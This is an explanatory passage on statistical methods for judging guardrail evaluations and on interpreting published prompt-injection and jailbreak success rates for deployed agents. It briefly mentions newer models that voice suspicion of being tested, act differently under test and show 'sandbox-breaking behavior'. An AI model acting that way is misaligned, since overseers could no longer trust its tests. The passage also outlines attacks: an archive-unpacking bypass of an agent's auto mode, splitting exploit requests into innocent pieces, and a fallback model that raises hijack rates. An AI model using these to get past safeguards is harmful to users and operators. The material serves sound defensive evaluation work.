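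With 30 comparisons, one or two results would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance even if none of the defences had any effect. Pratap and colleagues state that they don't adjust for this, and Phi-4's rise is the largest of the 30. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0017. Phi-4's p-value from the unpaired test is above this threshold, while the p-value for Granite's fall from 56% to 28% under a different defence is well below it.

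The Phi-4 result has other support. Before looking at the data, Pratap and colleagues predicted that SmoothLLM would not lower the ASR, and the earlier survey of jailbreak guardrails also found that SmoothLLM raised the average ASR.

The broader finding, that the ASR rose in 11 of the 30 comparisons, is weaker than it sounds. Seven of the 11 involve models that had refused all 100 prompts without a defence, so their ASR could only rise or stay the same. In one of those seven, Gemma 4's ASR rose from 0% to 5% with a perplexity filter. The filter only blocks prompts, so this rise probably came from randomness in the model or errors by the judge.

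Running the undefended model twice would have shown how much its results vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of check. It compares two samples from the same model, so any difference between them must be noise.

### Choosing the best of many attacks

Similar adjustments apply whenever a tester compares many guardrails or attacks. Young made 45 comparisons between ten guards and used Bonferroni's rule to lower the significance threshold to 0.0011. This rule is strict, so it can miss real differences. Holm's method gives the same protection against false findings and misses fewer real ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, offers both the Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg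 methods and corrects for every comparison made, including any the tester might prefer to leave out.

Reporting only the most successful of several attacks also exaggerates its success rate. Suppose a tester tries ten attacks on 50 goals each, and every attack has a true ASR of 10% against the guarded agent and 40% against the unguarded one. By luck alone, the highest measured ASR will average about 17% for the guarded agent and about 51% for the unguarded one. The difference between these two figures is about 34 points, but the true difference is 30.

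To avoid this, the tester can choose the best attack for each agent on half of the goals and measure it on the other half. This measures how well a single chosen attack works. A real attacker might instead try all ten on every goal. The relevant figure is then the share of goals that at least one of them achieves, with ten tries per goal. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting that share together with the result for every variant, the best result and the average. This takes no extra runs, because finding the best variant already requires testing them all.

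### Planning the number of attacks

A tester can estimate in advance how many attacks a paired test needs. Miller's formula, applied to results that are either success or failure, becomes:

number of attacks ≈ 7.85 × (share of attacks whose outcome changes − gap²) ÷ gap²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. A small pilot test can estimate the share of attacks whose outcome differs with and without the guardrail. Suppose the tester expects 15% of attacks to succeed only without the guardrail and 5% to succeed only with it. The share is then 20%, the gap is ten percentage points, and the test needs about 150 independent attacks. If each template has ten versions, and outcomes within a template have a correlation of 0.3, the test needs about 550 attacks from 55 templates.

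Tests need to be much larger when attacks rarely succeed. Kaur calculates that an unpaired test needs about 4,670 prompts for each version to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. If a well-trained model already refuses nearly everything on a list, testers will learn more about the guardrail from stronger attacks than from a longer list of weak ones.

The number of harmless tasks needs planning as well. Li and colleagues used only 30 per combination, and the intervals with and without the defence overlapped in all 15 combinations. This overlap doesn't show that the defence leaves benign utility unchanged, because a test with so few tasks would miss all but a large loss. The tester should decide on the largest acceptable loss before the test and require the whole interval for the loss to lie below it. Suppose the limit is three percentage points, the guardrail has no real effect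 on utility, and 10% of tasks change outcome by chance. The tester then needs about 870 tasks for the guardrail to have an 80% chance of passing, nine times as many as the 97 in AgentDojo's first version.

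## Reading published results for deployed agents

Some AI companies publish attack success rates (ASRs) for their own agents, with and without guardrails. Outsiders usually can't rerun these tests, but they can check whether the numbers support the company's conclusions. Anthropic's reports are useful for this because they cover a year in which the models, guardrails and attackers changed, and often give the counts behind the percentages.

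### Old and new safeguards in a browser

In November 2025, Anthropic reported how well its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, resisted prompt injections. The attacking program combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Classifiers scanned what the agent read and changed the agent's behaviour when they detected an injection. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

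| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |

Each percentage comes from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. For Opus 4.5, the old safeguards lowered the ASR by 0.4 points. Even if all the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would extend about 1.5 points either side of that, so the difference doesn't exceed sampling error. The real interval is wider because many attempts share an environment. For the two Sonnet models, the ASR fell by about three points, which is somewhat better evidence that the old safeguards helped.

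The improved safeguards almost certainly worked. For Opus 4.5, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by more than 80% relative to the old safeguards or the bare model, and it fell by similar proportions for the other models.

However, the 1.4% is a share of attempts, so it doesn't show how many environments the attacker eventually broke into. In 2,500 attempts, it would amount to 35 successes, which could all be in one environment or spread across all of them. The announcement also has no figures for legitimate tasks that the safeguards disrupted. Anthropic says a rate of about 1% is still a meaningful risk.

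### One attempt and 200 attempts

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the test report that Anthropic published with the model in February 2026, covers repeated injection attempts. VentureBeat reports its results for an agent that operates a computer through the graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the breach rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

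If each attempt independently had those odds, an attacker would almost always succeed within 200 tries, so the 78.6% success rate suggests that the agent resisted very well in some scenarios and badly in others.

The test may also have been small. Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios, and 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 out of 14. If this test also had 14, the safeguards protected a net three scenarios. Even if no scenario changed in the other direction, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.25, so the 21-point gap could easily be due to chance.

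For Opus 4.8, released in May, the card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 gives both kinds of count. In coding and computer use, the guardrail consists of probes, which inspect tool results for injections. In the browser it is "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. These results are for Opus 4.8 with its reasoning mode on:

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded, unguarded | Guarded | Scenarios breached, unguarded | Guarded |
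|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

In the coding test, the probes cut successful attempts by 70% but protected only about a third of the vulnerable scenarios. The first figure applies to an attacker with one try, and the second to an attacker with 200. The browser result is much better, but the rows can't show that auto mode beats the probes, because the attacks, tasks and number of tries differ.

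### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

With auto mode on, none of the browser attacks succeeded against Opus 5. The Decoder reported that, according to Anthropic, Opus 5 was nearly immune to injections in the company's own software.

If no attack succeeds in 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each, the result is still compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios, given ten such attempts at each. Dividing by all 1,290 attempts would lower the limit to 0.23%, but attempts at the same scenario aren't independent.

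The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Anthropic's September card describes a later version of this test, with 110 scenarios. Testers developed the attacks for that version against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then reused them. If the July attacks were also developed against an older model, the zero result shows that old attacks no longer work, but not that new ones would fail.

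Opus 5 is also a poor test of what auto mode adds, because it resisted every attempt in 118 of the 129 scenarios without any safeguards. The results for weaker models are more informative. Auto mode cut breached scenarios from 81 to 1 for Opus 4.8 and from 71 to 0 for Mythos 5.

Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, soon reported an attack that gets past auto mode in Anthropic's coding agent (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). The attack gets the agent to unpack an archive and run code that loads a malicious file as a side effect. Rehberger claims that it works 80% of the time, though this figure is not an average over many scenarios. In a few cases, auto mode stopped the agent from halting the harmful code. The attack shows why a zero on one product shouldn't reassure the users of another, although it doesn't contradict the browser test.

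The Opus 5 card also compares Claude with other companies' models on a benchmark of 1,130 fixed injections from Gray Swan, a security firm. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers ran Claude without additional safeguards but used the other models through their public interfaces, which may have hidden filters.

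Such filters would lower the rivals' rates, so the test may understate Claude's lead as a model. It doesn't compare the products either, because customers use Claude with its probes on. The attacks came from a contest in which Gemini 3.1 Pro was a target, so it faced attacks that people had tuned against it, and Anthropic marks Gemini's result as not comparable.

Google's own figures don't provide a clean comparison either, because Kurakin and colleagues' tests with and without filters differed in other ways too.

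### When a guardrail hands over to a weaker model

When Fable's filter for malicious cybersecurity use blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic first included this fallback in its injection tests in the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1, and the fallback seems to have made the agent easier to hijack.

The coding test used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Shade's attack success rate (ASR) against Fable 5.1 without probes was 9.26%, but Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

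The July results suggest how much the fallback contributed. In that card's version of the test, Shade's ASR was 0.45% against Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards. In September, it was 9.70% against Fable 5 with the fallback. The attacker doesn't seem to have improved between July and September, because Sonnet 5, which never fell back, had a rate of about 0.3% both times. A guardrail meant to stop misuse by users may therefore have raised the ASR of third-party attacks by about nine points, which is a robustness gap of about minus nine points. An evaluator who switches off the user filters as irrelevant before testing injections would miss this effect.

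A fixed list of attacks didn't reveal it either. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs that fell back to another model and 4 of the 5,471 that didn't, so the rates were almost the same (0.06% and 0.07%).

Gray Swan also trained a stronger version of Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the ASRs of both versions, with the models' reasoning mode on:

| Model | Earlier Shade, no probes | Earlier Shade, probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, probes |
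|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

For Fable 5.1, the probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded by about 78% against both attackers. But of the 40 scenarios, the number breached within 200 attempts fell from 31 to 18 against the earlier attacker and only from 38 to 36 against the stronger one. These scenario counts are more relevant to a buyer worried about persistent attackers.

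The stronger attacker succeeds least often against Sonnet 5 when the probes are off and against Fable 5.1 when they are on. The probes seem to miss most of the attacks that work on Sonnet 5, so a developer can't choose the model and the guardrail separately.

Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios, which is a fair reason not to treat 90.93% as a forecast for real users. But the test may be too easy for the defence in one respect. Gray Swan trained the earlier Shade against older Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. In the card, Anthropic doesn't mention any practice against the current probes, and an attacker who had practised on them would probably get past them more often.

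### Claimed jailbreaks and who grades them

The Fable 5.1 card describes a test of attacks by malicious users, in which an attacking model gets 400 calls to the guarded model. The attacking model can detect when a classifier blocks it and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. Each task has a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files, and code checks whether the attacker achieved it. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

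Outside testers at Trajectory Labs also attacked Fable 5.1, spending about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities. They never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of these, they had split the task into innocent-looking requests. In four of those ten, a second, weaker model helped turn the pieces into a working exploit.

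Anthropic doesn't treat the ten as violations because its policy allows each request. It also expects that less capable models could get similar results unaided. Whether they could is the right question, but the card doesn't report a test of it. Giving the same testers only the weaker model, for the same amount of time, would show whether Fable 5.1's pieces made a difference.

These tests measure the guarded ASR but not the robustness gap, because nobody repeated the attacks with the classifiers off. There is some evidence that the underlying model could have completed the tasks. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, built full exploits in 245 of 250 trials on known Firefox flaws.

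Soon after Claude Fable 5 launched in June, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*, by alphasignalai, describes screenshots by a user called Pliny the Liberator that show the model complying with high-risk requests.

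Screenshots aren't enough to settle such a dispute. A reader would also need to know how many attempts were made and which model answered, since blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. Someone would also have to check that the content worked and was on the list of things the classifiers should block.

Another jailbreak technique had more serious consequences because it prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. This detection rate covers one technique that the developer already knew about. It is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a reworked version, and it doesn't measure how many of the blocked attempts would have produced anything dangerous.

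Anthropic has since proposed a scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

If the first score is zero, the overall grade is zero. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone knew of the flaw. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same behaviour would score zero.

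The scale makes claims more precise, but readers have to keep its definitions in mind. For example, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a *critical* jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but a technique that produces a dangerous exploit for one type of target, and that only its discoverer knows, might not count as critical. Anthropic also grades jailbreaks of its own models, so an outside grader would make the results more convincing.

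**Bug bounties.** A bounty brings in people with ideas that the company's testers lack. Alphasignalai reports that the public bounty for Fable 5 had drawn about 100,000 attempts by 5 June. Dividing successful attacks by that number wouldn't give a meaningful ASR, because many attempts may be small variations by the same few people, and someone with a good attack may sell it or keep it private. Bounties also usually lack an unguarded agent for comparison. One confirmed break proves that the guardrail can fail, but a month without one could just mean that the prize was too small.

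The timing of publication is also a problem. Anthropic published the Opus 5 card while it was still setting up the model's bounty, so early buyers had to rely on tests with attackers trained on older models.

### An outside test of three models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), an outside researcher at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran automated jailbreaks on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and added Fable 5.1 some months later. The test has 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A jailbreak counts only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classify the answer as harmful.

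The table covers the two attacks that all three models faced. One searches through many rewritings of a request, and the other reframes it once in a persuasive way:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| ASR, persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| ASR, both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

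In Franco's tests, attacks succeeded three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, while Anthropic found the two models about equally robust. Both findings can be true because Anthropic tested cybersecurity, where Franco's rates are also low for both models (0.28% and 1.17%). Fable 5.1 did worst in areas that its cybersecurity and biology classifiers don't target, such as psychological manipulation, where attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time.

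Anthropic's own figures partly support Franco's result. In its tests of plainly harmful requests without the production safeguards, the share of harmless responses fell from 96.94% for Fable 5 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1. With the instructions Anthropic adds in its chat app, both models scored about 99.5%. A developer who builds on the bare model would therefore see a decline that is mostly absent in the app.

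The size of the increase is less certain than its direction because Franco used a newer attacking model on Fable 5.1 and didn't rerun Fable 5 with it. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many of the judges' five votes are needed to count a jailbreak. Opus 4.8 comes out worst if one or two votes are enough, while Fable 5 does best under every rule.

Franco also recalculates the search results using only the attempts that got an answer. The ASRs for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are then almost equal (10.1% and 9.7%), so Fable 5's advantage came mainly from not answering. Some of the empty responses may be blocks by Anthropic's classifiers. On requests to develop exploits, both Fable models had an ASR of exactly zero, compared with 21.9% for Opus 4.8. The recalculated figures help show where the protection comes from, but an operator should use the original ones, since a blocked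 attack does no harm. Without a version of Fable with its classifiers off, the study can't separate the classifiers' contribution from the model's.

### When a result expires

A published ASR describes one combination of model, guardrail, tools and attacker. Anthropic's reports include examples of each of them changing the result:

- **Model:** Franco's persuasion attack worked far more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, although Fable 5.1 was newer.
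- **Guardrail:** Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are equally robust, but a buyer should ask for both models' ASRs against the same attacker.
- **Tools:** Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one coding environment, but not when it operated a graphical interface.
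- **Attacker:** The stronger Shade raised the ASR against the unguarded Opus 5 in the coding test from 2.68% to 90.93%.

Corrections can also make a result obsolete. Gray Swan discovered that reasoning had been on in runs labelled as having it off. In the computer-use test, the corrected ASR for Opus 5 without reasoning was 3.57%, up from 0.39% in July, though the September test also added the fallback.

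The benchmark may also change. Gray Swan's list of injections grew from 1,130 to 1,804 between the two cards, and Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Fable 5.1's rate on the new list was 1.0%, almost 80% lower than Opus 5's on the same list. Comparing it with Opus 5's July figure of 2.0% would wrongly suggest a reduction of only half.

Suppose the developer of the email agent wants to move to a new model. A retest could go like this:

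1. Run the old attacks and harmless tasks on the old and new models in the same week, each with and without the guardrail. These four arms show whether a change comes from the model or from how well the guardrail works with it.
2. Switch on every other filter and fallback that the product uses, and log which model gave each answer.
3. Start a fresh adaptive search against the new combination, using the strongest attacker available.
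4. Add the attacks that have worked since the last test, including any from bounties and real incidents.
5. Save the versions, settings and thresholds with the results, so that the next tester can repeat the run.

A small part of this test should also run on a schedule, because a provider can change its filters without releasing a new model. The test tasks should look as much as possible like the product's ordinary work, because recent models may suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

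Attack lists need replacing when they become too easy. Anthropic retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because several generations of Claude had scored at or near the maximum, so it could no longer distinguish them. A tester who replaces a list should run both the old and new lists once on the same agents, so that later results can be compared with earlier ones.
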